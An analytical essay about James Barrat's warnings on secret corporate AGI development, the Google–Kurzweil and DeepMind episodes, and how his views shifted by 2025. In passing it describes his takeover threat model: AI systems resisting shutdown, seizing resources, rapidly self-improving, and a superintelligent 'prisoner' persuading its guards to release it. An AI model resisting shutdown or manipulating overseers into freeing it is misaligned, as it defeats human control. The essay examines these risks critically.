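# James Barrat on secrecy and the corporate pursuit of artificial general intelligence

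## Barrat, his book and the AI companies of 2012 and 2013

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker who has written two books on the dangers of artificial intelligence, *Our Final Invention* (2013) and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, he warned that rich companies, especially Google, and startups working in secret might build machines as intelligent as people while the public knew little about it and outsiders couldn't check the work. He wrote this two years before OpenAI existed, when most AI researchers gave human-level machines little thought. Whether he was right depends partly on what he feared such machines would do and partly on what companies were building at the time.

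### From television to AI

Barrat had spent about twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and American public television when his first book came out. Most of the films dealt with archaeology and exploration, with subjects such as the Gospel of Judas, the tomb of Herod the Great and cave diving in the Bahamas. He also came to AI through a film. According to *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013), he was working in 2000 on a documentary about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who created *2001* with Kubrick.

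Kurzweil and Brooks both assumed that people would one day share the planet with intelligent machines, and neither was worried. Barrat recalled for Science Book a Day (2013) that Kurzweil was unworried because the robots would be made by people rather than arriving like alien invaders. Clarke thought machines would eventually dominate mankind. Barrat has reported Clarke's words differently over the years. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he credited Clarke with "something like" the argument that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, and that more intelligent machines would steer it instead. In 2013 he had made the same argument in his own voice. Clarke's exact wording is probably lost, but he is the pessimist of the three in every version, and Barrat has always named the interview with him as the origin of the book.

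He then began asking people who built AI what could go wrong. He chose to write a book because he thought the subject involved too much information for a film, and he wrote it for readers with no technical training. Thomas Dunne Books published it on October 1, 2013. The book relies largely on his conversations with researchers, which were better suited to recording their beliefs than to uncovering what their employers kept secret.

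### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barrat also calls human-level AI, is AI that matches human ability across a broad range of mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be useless for anything else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

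Barrat connects AGI to superintelligence through the intelligence explosion, an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He reasoned that designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that outdid people at every mental task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

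Barrat puts numbers to this in an invented story in *Our Final Invention*. A program that its makers call the Busy Child rewrites its own code every few minutes, and each rewrite makes it 3 percent more intelligent. The gains compound, so its intelligence doubles after about 24 rewrites and grows a thousandfold after about 234. That fits within the two days Barrat allows if each rewrite takes about twelve minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but the premise is more doubtful because it requires the gain to stay at 3 percent however hard the next improvement is to find. If each rewrite yielded less than the one before, the program could level off long before it far surpassed its makers.

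*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of Barrat's book that the website io9 reprinted, includes a condition that people who quote Good tend to drop. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had also opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. Barrat learned from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, that Good had changed his mind. Pendleton gave Barrat a biographical note from 1998 in which Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". Good thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

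Barrat argues that a sufficiently capable system built to reach a goal would tend to acquire energy and money, improve itself and resist shutdown, because each of these helps with almost any goal. Such a machine could harm people without hating them, just as farmers, he observes, plow up the dens of field mice without bearing them any ill will. Humans evolved empathy, but a machine would have only as much regard for people as its makers managed to program, and in 2013 nobody knew whether they could. It therefore matters who gets to AGI first. If the first machine able to improve itself pulled ahead of all rivals within days, its makers would have no second try, and nobody else would have time to correct their mistakes. Barrat held that a handful of people should never be able to decide whether so many others live or die.

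Few specialists shared his alarm. Seth Baum, who heads a research institute on global catastrophes, reviewed the book for Scientific American that October in *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?* He reported that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and that even the small group working on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when. Baum, who knew Barrat and whose research the book cites, doubted that AI would be as transformative as Barrat expected, but he thought the chance large enough to deserve serious attention. Barrat had also informally polled some AI makers, and their average date for AGI was 2045. A few said 2100, and even fewer said never.

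### Who was building what

In his opening chapter Barrat names several organizations whose work, he thought, might lead to human-level AI. They included Google, DARPA (the research agency of the US Defense Department) and five small companies: Cycorp, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems and Vicarious. He called their projects "cognitive architectures", meaning designs for a whole mind rather than programs for a single task. In interviews he added IBM and the National Security Agency. He expected money to drive the work. He imagined a thousand machines, each as intelligent as someone with a PhD and sold for the price of a computer, working day and night on cancer research or weapons, and asked who would not want to invest in that.

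IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was the most famous AI system of the day. Barrat told Science Book a Day that it belonged to a new kind of computer designed to work like a brain. That was too generous, since in his book he describes Watson as running many searches in parallel and assigning a probability to each possible answer. This was an impressive way to win a quiz, but it was far from general intelligence. By late 2013 IBM was preparing Watson for the US medical licensing exam, hoping to sell it as an aid to doctors.

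Numenta and Vicarious, which were both open about their ambitions, were closer to what Barrat had in mind. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot handheld computer, had founded Numenta on the theory that the brain works mainly by recognizing patterns and that software built on the same principle could reach AGI. Dileep George, once Numenta's chief technology officer, had left to head Vicarious, which promised in its slogan to build software that thinks and learns like a human.

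The opening chapter's list does not include DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two partners had founded in London in 2010. It became widely known only when Google bought it in early 2014, for more than $600 million according to an MIT Technology Review article copied on massless.info.

Google's relevant work was in neural networks. These programs are made of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on brain cells, and learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Engineers at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-range projects such as the self-driving car, started a large neural-network effort in 2011. PhoneArena's *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close* reported in December 2012 that the network had become a huge part of speech recognition on Android phones, which was used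 for voice search, spoken commands and dictation. The network also helped Google Now, an assistant app, choose which information to show a user.

Barrat expected neural networks to play a large part in AGI, but he did not foresee how fast they would come to dominate. He disliked them because nobody could explain what happened between a network's input and its output, and he concluded that nobody could ever prove one safe. While he was writing his book, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told him that the field needed a technical breakthrough. In 2017 Barrat said that deep learning seemed to be that breakthrough, and that its rise had surprised everyone who followed AI.

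A stealth company hides its work, or even its existence, usually to protect intellectual property. A startup with a good idea and little money has reason to keep larger rivals from copying the idea. Barrat gave the same explanation to Mountain Beltway in 2017, when he said that "a lot" of stealth companies were developing AI. He gave no count, and a reliable one would be hard to get because a survey would miss the best-hidden firms. A company can also be open about its goal, as Vicarious was, while telling outsiders nothing about its progress.

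### Google hires Ray Kurzweil

On Friday, December 14, 2012, Kurzweil announced that he would join Google the following Monday as Director of Engineering. Kurzweil, then 64, had invented the first machine that read print aloud to blind people. He had also become the best-known forecaster of machine intelligence, predicting that computers would match humans by 2029. Google had already funded Singularity University, which he had helped to found.

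9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012) reported that Kurzweil would work on new projects involving machine learning and language processing. His own statement was broader and vaguer. He recalled that people had called him unrealistic in 1999 for predicting self-driving cars and phones that answer questions, and he looked forward to working on "some of the hardest problems in computer science". He did not mention AGI or any plan to copy the brain.

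Google's comment came from Peter Norvig, its director of research, in reply to an inquiry from the news agency AFP. In AFP's report, *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), Norvig praised Kurzweil's reading machine and his "ambitious, long-term thinking", and said that his approach to problems would be "incredibly valuable to projects we're working on at Google". He did not name the projects, and Silicon UK noted that Google gave no further detail about them.

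More details came out over the following months, nearly all from Kurzweil. In July 2012 he met Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, to discuss his forthcoming book *How to Create a Mind*, and told him that he wanted to start a company. Press and Appearances' *Deep learning* (2013), an MIT Technology Review article reposted on a site that collects Kurzweil's press coverage, reports that the company was meant to build a truly intelligent computer, one that could understand language and then draw inferences and make decisions on its own. He and Page soon agreed that this would take data and computing power on Google's scale. In insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014), Kurzweil recalls that Page told him "Do it here" and offered him as much independence as he had in his own firms.

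The job that came out of the meeting had a narrower aim than the company Kurzweil had imagined. He summed it up as helping to bring natural language understanding to Google. In January 2013, in Press and Appearances' *Q&A* (2013), he explained that existing search treated a text more or less as a bag of words, and that a search engine could do much more if it understood the meaning of billions of web pages and books. He also wanted the system to know each user's concerns. A year later he compared his plans with IBM's Watson in remarks to the Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*. He said Watson had read 200 million pages without understanding their implications, and that he meant to have a computer read tens of billions.

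In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the part of the brain that does the thinking, as a self-organizing hierarchy of pattern recognizers. Heller (2013), in *Roadmap for creating Singooglarity?*, reports the claim that this theory offered a roadmap to superintelligence, and mentions that the book had drawn criticism, including from the psychologist Gary Marcus.

### What Kurzweil's team produced

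The team's best-known product is a version of Smart Reply, the feature that offers a few short answers under an incoming email. Google had introduced the feature in November 2015, before Kurzweil's group took it up. The original system read a message word by word and then composed possible replies word by word, which used a great deal of computing power. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, describe a method that uses less. Their network turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its content, does the same for possible replies, and scores how well each reply fits. It does this in two layers, the second more abstract than the first. Strope and Kurzweil link this design to the way people understand language, so the product used a very modest form of Kurzweil's theory of the brain. The lower computing needs made it practical to offer Smart Reply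 in Gmail, where the older system had served only Inbox, a smaller Google email app.

The team published its method in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), a technical paper that lists Kurzweil as the last of nine authors. In April 2018 the group released two public demonstrations, which Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) present in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*. Semantris was a word-association game. Talk to Books let a user type a question or a remark, then searched every sentence in more than 100,000 books for good responses, whether or not they shared keywords with it. The models had learned what a good response looks like from a billion pairs of sentences resembling conversation. Kurzweil and Bernstein conceded that the tool looked at one sentence at a time and could take a good match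 out of context. They also released a trained language model for outside programmers to use in their own work.

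## Barrat's 2013 warning and the dispute over Google

Barrat inferred what companies were probably doing from what they stood to gain. Most of the dispute over Google is about whether that inference was justified.

### From profit to haste

The argument starts with a price. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat predicted that a virtual human brain sold for what a computer costs would be "the most lucrative commodity in history". He called profit the main motive of a race that had already begun. AGI, he said, was "job number one" for Google, IBM and smaller companies such as Vicarious and Deep Thought, as well as for DARPA, the National Security Agency and governments and companies abroad. (Deep Thought was a chess computer of the 1980s, so he may have meant DeepMind.)

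Competitors for a prize that large have good reason to hide their methods. Barrat expected Google and IBM to keep their secrets from the public and from each other. He expected the same of governments, since the US Defense Department would not want to open its laboratories to China or Israel, and those countries would not want to open theirs to the US.

He then argued that secrecy leads to haste, borrowing from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the idea of a technological "Singularity". Vinge compared the pursuit of superintelligence with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side attacked because each knew the other could destroy it in return. A country has to know something about its enemy's arsenal to be deterred by it, but developers who work in secret have no such information about one another. In a passage of his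 book that appears in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat wrote: "No one will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume someone else is." A laboratory that thinks it is behind will hurry, even though, in Barrat's view, winning is hardly worthwhile, since the winner is merely the first to face the Busy Child, the runaway program in his invented story.

In a 1993 essay that Barrat quotes, Vinge argued that laws could not stop this, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance.

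Rivalry could do further damage once the machine existed, by giving its makers a reason to release it. In his opening chapter, Barrat asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent prisoner guarded by mice. The mice have enemies, the cats, who are no doubt building their own superintelligence. The prisoner can promise to protect the mice from whatever the cats invent, and that promise alone, without any offer of riches, may persuade them to let it out.

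Safety work suffers most in such a race. Barrat wanted AI makers to share ideas about security, which would require showing competitors something of their designs. He also described a slower way of building AI, which he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose Self-Aware Systems was one of the five small companies in Barrat's opening chapter. In this "scaffolding" approach, developers would first build an AI they could prove safe, then use it to help build a more capable one that was also provably safe, and so on. A company that believed it was losing would be tempted to skip the proofs.

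The weakest step in Barrat's argument is the claim that companies will rush because they don't know how far their rivals have got. A manager who can't see what rivals are doing may just as easily assume that they are getting nowhere as that they are ahead. In 2013, so few researchers took AGI seriously that it was more natural to assume rivals were getting nowhere. Barrat's argument is much stronger for an industry whose leaders already believe that AGI is close.

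Barrat's one real case of powerful AI used in secret came from government. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the National Security Agency was collecting phone and internet records on a huge scale. Barrat pointed out that the records would have been useless without advanced data-mining software, which he counted as AI, and concluded that the agency had built tools too powerful for it to use responsibly. The case supports his general point that outsiders may learn of a secret program only through a leak, but it is weaker evidence about Google and has little to do with AGI.

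### His claims about Google

In November 2013, Barrat told Science Book a Day that Google had hired Kurzweil to run a project to reverse engineer the brain and create AGI. He called it "the Manhattan Project of intelligent machines", which suggests a vast secret program with a single goal. Kurzweil's actual assignment was to help Google's software understand language, and his team published its methods.

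A month later the columnist Matt Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, brought the contrast between an open IBM and a silent Google to Washington Post readers. Miller had interviewed Barrat for 41 minutes on his KCRW podcast, and the column paraphrases nearly everything it takes from him. Miller reports Barrat as saying that IBM had been "laudably transparent" about its plans to turn Watson into a medical diagnostician. In the next sentence Miller writes that Google "isn't talking" and mentions two suggestive hires, Kurzweil and a former head of DARPA. He does not attribute the charge of silence to anyone, so it could be Barrat's or his own.

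The former DARPA head, Regina Dugan, ran an advanced-projects group at Motorola Mobility, the phone maker that Google then owned. The group worked mainly on consumer hardware. Her move to Google shows that the company wanted people who had managed ambitious research for the military, but we can learn very little about AGI from it.

The contrast with IBM is also weak. Publicity helped IBM sell Watson, while Google had no comparable product to advertise. Barrat was also inconsistent about the contrast, since he named IBM alongside Google in the Smithsonian interview as a company that would guard its secrets. Google did disclose some of its AI research. *AI at Google* (2022), a blog post that quotes the business scholar Thomas Davenport, describes how Google Brain, Google X's neural-network project, worked with the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. By 2012 the project's network had learned to identify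 cats in images, and Google's researchers published the result that year.

Miller quotes only one remark from Barrat at any length, and it is on a different subject. When jokingly asked whether he was buying a desert island, Barrat replied that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses to flee to if things went wrong. He did not say how many or name any of them.

Some readers thought Barrat read too much into corporate silence. Allison Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a US Air Force journal, compares his book with Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Berke writes that Barrat "draws sinister conclusions from the secrecy of large companies like Google". She presents this as part of his larger method of asking who would want to build an AI and what their motives suggested about the goals they would give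 it.

### A conference, an agency and public pressure

Barrat admitted that he had no complete solution. The obvious approach was to give machines a moral sense, but he thought this extremely hard to program because people disagree about morality and their norms change. His practical proposals, which he set out most fully for Smithsonian magazine, were meant to get developers to talk to one another.

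Barrat wanted AI researchers to hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s. Biologists who had learned to splice DNA from different organisms suspended some of their research and met there to agree on safety rules. Barrat credited those rules with preventing accidents, so far as anyone knew, while allowing gene therapy and genetically modified crops to go ahead. He also wanted a permanent partnership between governments and companies in which AI makers would share ideas about security. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, but with corporations taking part. He thought neither companies nor armies would open up by choice, so he counted on public awareness to change policy.

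Both models fit his own description of the industry rather badly. The biologists at Asilomar worked mostly in universities, published their results and knew who else was doing similar experiments. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and they start from the sites and stocks that governments have declared. A startup that hides its existence would not send anyone to a conference, and its research would leave few physical traces for inspectors. Both models would first require some form of compulsory disclosure, and Barrat did not specify what companies should disclose or to whom.

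He was also unclear about how much safety work was under way. In Miller's paraphrase, everyone in the field knew of the risk from runaway AI but "no one spends any time on it". In the Smithsonian interview, Barrat himself said that a lot of AI makers were doing something, and pointed to the scientists who advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. But he also said that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were almost alone in addressing the problem. He seems to have meant that many researchers were sympathetic but very few worked on it. He blamed this partly on money, since many of them depended on DARPA contracts and avoided questions they thought political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the habit of assuming that what has never happened won't happen.

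### The case against a secret project

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disputed Barrat's claim about Google in a February 2014 review. According to McCluskey, Barrat insists in the book that Google must have an AGI project, even though Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, had denied it. McCluskey says Barrat's only evidence was that Google thought something like AGI would be desirable. McCluskey drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if Google wanted AGI and still had no project, it probably didn't believe it had the skill to do useful work on one. He thought this was sensible because earlier attempts at AGI had failed so often.

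Nobody disputed that Google was interested in AGI. Its co-founder Larry Page had talked for years about a search engine that would understand everything in the world, and *Larry Page on AI* (2007) quotes him as saying of AI that "it's not as far off as many people think". But his enthusiasm is weak evidence of a secret project, because he would have talked this way even if Google only planned to start one later or simply enjoyed the idea. Barrat's reasoning also left Google with no good answer, since silence looked like secrecy and a believer could attribute a denial from its director of research to secrecy too.

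Ben Goertzel, who ran the AGI company Novamente, gave a talk on AGI at Google in May 2007. He had told Norvig beforehand that some people in the field suspected Google of running a top-secret AGI project, and Norvig joked about it when he introduced him. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) recalls the story from memory. Page had asked whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "Strong AI", an older name for machines with humanlike minds. Norvig altered his planning software, which did not run far enough into the future, and entered human-level intelligence under 2030. Within an hour a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

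Goertzel took the joke as a half-serious forecast that AGI was 23 years away, and possibly as a way of making it somebody else's problem. He concluded that Google was not seriously trying to build it. If he was wrong, he wrote, either dozens of Google's scientists were very good actors or the project was hidden even from the research staff at headquarters, and he thought both unlikely.

Goertzel also thought that Google would fail if it tried to build AGI. Google hired great programmers and applied clever code to huge quantities of data, but he believed that AGI required a deep theory of how thinking works. An anonymous friend who had interviewed there told him that the company had plenty of money and engineers but too few thinkers. When a reader pointed out that Google's internal papers listed having the world's top AI laboratory as a goal, Goertzel agreed, but said that in practice this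 meant narrow AI. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it".

Goertzel admitted that he had a stake in the matter. For society's sake he wished that Google would fund AGI, but as the head of a small competitor he preferred that it didn't. His evidence was also six years old when Barrat's book came out, and Google had since started its large neural-network effort. He had conceded that Google could begin an AGI project at any time, at trivial cost relative to its resources. That concession matters to anyone worried about secrecy, because outsiders would have had no reliable way to learn that such a project had begun.

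McCluskey's other main objection was to the speed of Barrat's intelligence explosion. He called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours the weakest claim in the book, and complained that Barrat gave the many AGI researchers who dismissed it no reason to believe it. He asked why Barrat paid so little attention to the possibility that an AGI would take years to surpass people. The speed affects how dangerous secrecy would be. If the process took several years instead of the two days in Barrat's story, employees could talk, rivals could catch up and governments could step in, although a determined company might still hide a great deal.

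### Google buys DeepMind

In January 2014, less than four months after Barrat's book appeared, news broke that Google was buying DeepMind. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, puts the price at £400 million ($658 million) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. DeepMind had no significant product, but it had very good researchers and an unusual aim. Hassabis hoped to make it the first company to create AGI, according to Knowles (2026) in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of the biography.

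DeepMind's early finances only partly fit Barrat's account of investors. He had asked who wouldn't want to invest in a human-level mind, but in 2010 almost no one did. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis raised $2 million from the investor Peter Thiel for half the company, a very poor price, because he could find no one else willing to pay for an AI startup whose first product was more than a decade off. Thiel's partners later lost patience and asked where the product was. Within a few years, however, Google was keen to buy DeepMind, Hassabis had visited Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook to keep up the pressure on Google, and Elon Musk had made his own approach. Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk lacked the computing power AI research would need. The money Barrat expected did arrive, and the need for computers favored the kind of rich company he worried about. Google went on to spend nearly a billion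 dollars a year on DeepMind's research.

The purchase settled part of the dispute by showing that Google wanted AGI enough to pay heavily for a company devoted to it. From then on, Google had an AGI project, regardless of what Norvig had said earlier.

Google's purchase of DeepMind supports the skeptics' view that Google did not already have a secret AGI project in 2013. A company with a promising project of its own would have had less reason to pay so much for someone else's, and Goertzel had predicted just such a deal. The purchase is not proof, since Google already had a strong deep-learning group and bought DeepMind anyway, but no hidden AGI project from before the purchase has since come to light. Barrat was right that Google wanted AGI but seems to have been wrong that it was already building it in secret. Goertzel's prediction held up better than his reasoning, because the great advances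 of the following decade came largely from the combination of engineering and data that he had thought inadequate.

DeepMind would also have been a better example for Barrat than Kurzweil's team. It was an obscure startup that was trying to build AGI and compared itself with the atomic bomb program. Mallaby recalls Hassabis's delight that DeepMind's first office stood near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which made the company "the new Manhattan Project". But DeepMind was less secretive than the kind of stealth company Barrat described. In December 2013, before the sale, its researchers published a paper on a program that had learned to play Atari video games.

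DeepMind's founders shared some of Barrat's fears, and they tried to write a safeguard into the sale. That January, The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. No other large AI company had then promised anything as close to outside oversight. But Google never published the members' names, so the public could not judge how independent they were or what they could forbid.

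Hassabis's own answer to the danger of a race was to gather the best AI developers into a single team, but the plan did not last long. *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography, quotes his account of a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans. The board appears never to have met again. In 2015 Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a rival, and Hassabis was angry because he believed that Musk and Hoffman had used what they learned at the meeting. Musk had other motives, including his alarm when Page called the worry that AI might replace humanity "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favor of one's own species.

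Barrat wanted AI makers to share what they knew for the sake of safety, but he expected competition to discourage them. At DeepMind, a few powerful men did share such knowledge in private, and Hassabis believed this helped create his most serious competitor.

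## How Barrat changed his account, 2014 to 2026

After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Barrat no longer had to guess whether the company wanted AGI, but he changed his account of the industry only gradually. In 2013 he had mainly feared work that the public couldn't see. By 2023 he was at least as worried about products that companies had released to everyone too soon.

### Products and profit, 2014 to 2017

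In 2014 Barrat gave a keynote at a Purdue University conference on the risks of new technology. In his abstract, in Purdue's *Dawn or Doom*, he expected machines to match and then surpass human intelligence "within the next few decades". That was close to 2045, the average date from his informal poll of AI makers.

In an essay for HuffPost the following April, Barrat listed Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, among those who had recently warned about intelligent machines. Most of the secrets in the essay belong to governments. Barrat described an "unacknowledged arms race" in battlefield robots, which more than 50 nations were developing, and wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly broken into overseas cables belonging to Yahoo and Google, his main suspect in 2013.

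More than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Barrat charged that AI makers were, with few exceptions, "developing products, not exploring safety and ethics". He noted that forecasters expected AI products to create trillions of dollars in value over the next decade, and asked why some fraction of that shouldn't pay for research on controlling the machines. In the essay, he credited the argument about self-protective machines in his book to Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2015), in *Huffington Post article supporting our work!*, called the essay "powerful".

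He took this further in his March 2017 interview with Mountain Beltway. He said a "huge economic wind" was driving AI, and cited a McKinsey forecast that AI and automation would create between $10 trillion and $25 trillion of value by 2025. He thought so much money almost guaranteed "haste, not stewardship". In 2013 he had argued that the pursuit of profit led to secrecy, which led to haste, but now he argued that the money alone was enough to make companies hurry. This version is stronger because it drops the doubtful assumption about what managers believe when they can't see what their rivals are doing.

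Barrat kept part of his argument about secrecy. He still spoke of stealth companies and said that the field was advancing "behind closed doors". He added that the world would have been better off if nuclear fission hadn't been developed in secret. That comparison is weaker than it sounds. German chemists published the discovery of fission in January 1939, and physicists such as Leo Szilard then urged their colleagues to stop publishing so that Nazi Germany could not use the results. The secrecy that followed hid the bomb from the public, but it began partly as a safety measure.

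His one example of a stealth company was also weak. He said that the investor Peter Thiel had "just unveiled" one that turned out to have helped the NSA spy on Americans. He almost certainly meant Palantir, a data-analysis firm that Thiel co-founded in 2003. Palantir had already been well known for years, and it was not trying to build AGI. A few weeks earlier, The Intercept had reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Palantir's software helped the NSA and allied agencies search the data they collected. As in 2013, Barrat's evidence of secret AI came from Snowden's leaks about government surveillance.

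He had also changed his mind about who was likely to build AGI. In 2013 he had named DARPA and the NSA alongside the companies. In 2017 he said that the military lacked the best programmers, who had gone to Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Baidu and others. He still expected well-funded armies to produce dangerous weapons and malware. The companies he now named were among the most closely watched in the world, so they could hardly hide that they existed, though they could hide unfinished work. He was not following Google's research very closely, though. He described Kurzweil as the head of its AI effort, but Kurzweil led only one team, and Google had owned DeepMind for three years.

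Deep learning had shortened Barrat's forecast. He agreed with Kurzweil that AGI would arrive in about 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2025. The 2025 date was wrong by his own account, since he was still describing AGI that year as the industry's next big goal.

In 2013 Barrat counted on public awareness to change policy, and in March 2017 he still thought that enough informed people could force businesses to take safety seriously. By September 2017, on the novelist Rob Reid's podcast After On, he sounded less sure. According to Boing Boing (2017), Barrat asked listeners to imagine the Centers for Disease Control issuing a serious warning about vampires. The laughter would take time to stop, and he thought Hollywood had led people to react the same way to warnings about AI. He said that perhaps only an accident or "a near-death experience" would make people take the danger seriously.

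### ChatGPT and the 2023 preface

ChatGPT got the public's attention after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using it. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous quantity of writing. In 2023, *Our Final Invention* came out again with a new preface.

Barrat was pleased that many researchers had by then joined him in warning about AI, but he ended the preface by saying he was frightened. He blamed greedy chief executives, whom he called "tech bros", for releasing language models to the public without control, whereas in 2013 he had complained that such people would show the public too little.

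The publisher, Quercus Books, credits the original book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" that it sees "ripping through our culture". This stretches I. J. Good's term, which referred to machines that design better machines. By 2023, ChatGPT's popularity had grown rapidly, but engineers were still designing its successors, so the book's central prediction remained untested.

### The companies in *The Intelligence Explosion*

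Barrat's second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, published in September 2025, is largely about companies that compete in public. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argues that fierce competition between firms such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft is driving the danger. He says they have released unpredictable models and are racing to build AGI without fully understanding or addressing the risks. Of the four, only Google was on his 2013 list of likely AGI builders.

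Barrat summarizes the book himself in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*. He calls generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, a black box that even its designers can't explain, which was also his objection to neural networks in 2013. Models also "hallucinate", or state falsehoods confidently. His example is an imaginary chatbot answer about chocolate and memory that cites a Stanford study, a scientist and a figure of 73 percent, none of them real. As models grow, they also gain skills that nobody programmed, such as translating languages or writing code, so a company may not know what its next model can do until it has built it.

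Barrat quotes Stuart Russell's complaint that developers have no idea how these systems work and are "releasing it to hundreds of millions of people", along with access to credit cards, bank accounts and social media. In Barrat's 2013 parable, the prisoner had to persuade the mice to let it out, but the developers Russell describes need no persuading to release their systems.

By 2025, Barrat also saw more than profit at stake. He wrote that year that whoever reaches AGI first could dominate global industries and "set the rules for everyone else", and whoever controls a superintelligence could gain unprecedented power over the rest of the world. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it is already rich.

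A reader's summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* on Goodreads includes more of Barrat's argument about regulators. Authors and artists object that AI companies trained models on their work without permission or payment, and some have sued. The companies reply that they need copyrighted material to make progress and that American law allows its use as "fair use", an exception to copyright that courts had barely tested on AI. They lobby governments to interpret the law this way. Barrat sees this as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. He also accuses the companies of sidelining their safety teams.

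The copyright fight is good evidence that AI companies will press governments to protect their business. It is weaker evidence of regulatory capture, because lobbying becomes capture only when it succeeds, and a company that fights over copyright may still accept safety rules. But Barrat's general concern is reasonable. The companies know more about their systems than any government does, and they have far more to lose from strict rules than most voters think they themselves have to gain.

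Barrat gives his own remedies in one sentence at the end of his summary, asking for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency". In 2013 he had at least pointed to two models, the Asilomar conference and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The newer list puts more weight on compulsion, though, which both models would have needed. It is also in tension with Vernor Vinge's argument, quoted in Barrat's first book, that laws can't stop the race.

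Barrat's older fear of hidden projects has not disappeared. Kirkus Reviews mentions an expert in the book who imagines that others would have to destroy rogue data centers developing AI without any checks. In 2025 his speaking agency, Macmillan Speakers, still advertised a talk on its page *James Barrat* about Google, IBM, DARPA and the NSA developing machines to match human intelligence.

### Hidden work and hasty release

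Barrat's later work describes both the companies and their models as opaque. He had already raised the idea that models could be opaque, but he now gave it more emphasis. Sid Perkins's Science News review of the first book quotes Barrat's prediction that human-level systems would probably be "unpredictable and inscrutable all of the time". Barrat had also told Smithsonian magazine that people needed "a science for understanding" superintelligent machines before sharing the planet with them. In 2013 he was describing future machines, but by 2023 people were using inscrutable models for homework.

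The two kinds of opacity need different remedies. A law can make a secretive company reveal only what it knows, and an inspector with full access to a model's code and training data might still be unable to predict its behavior. If Barrat is right about black boxes, transparency will do less than he hopes unless someone also develops the science he asked for in 2013. Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside these models, so his claim that designers can't explain it is a little too strong, but a full explanation is still a long way off.

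His two complaints seem to conflict. Keeping a model in the laboratory until it is safe leaves the public knowing less about it, while releasing it lets millions of people find its faults but also exposes them to those faults. AI companies have defended early release by arguing that society adapts better if it meets weak systems before strong ones. ChatGPT gives that argument some support, because its release alerted far more people to AI than Barrat's warnings had. The argument works best for faults that show up quickly and do limited harm, and much less well for the kind of machine Barrat fears most, which might leave nobody a chance to learn from the first mistake.

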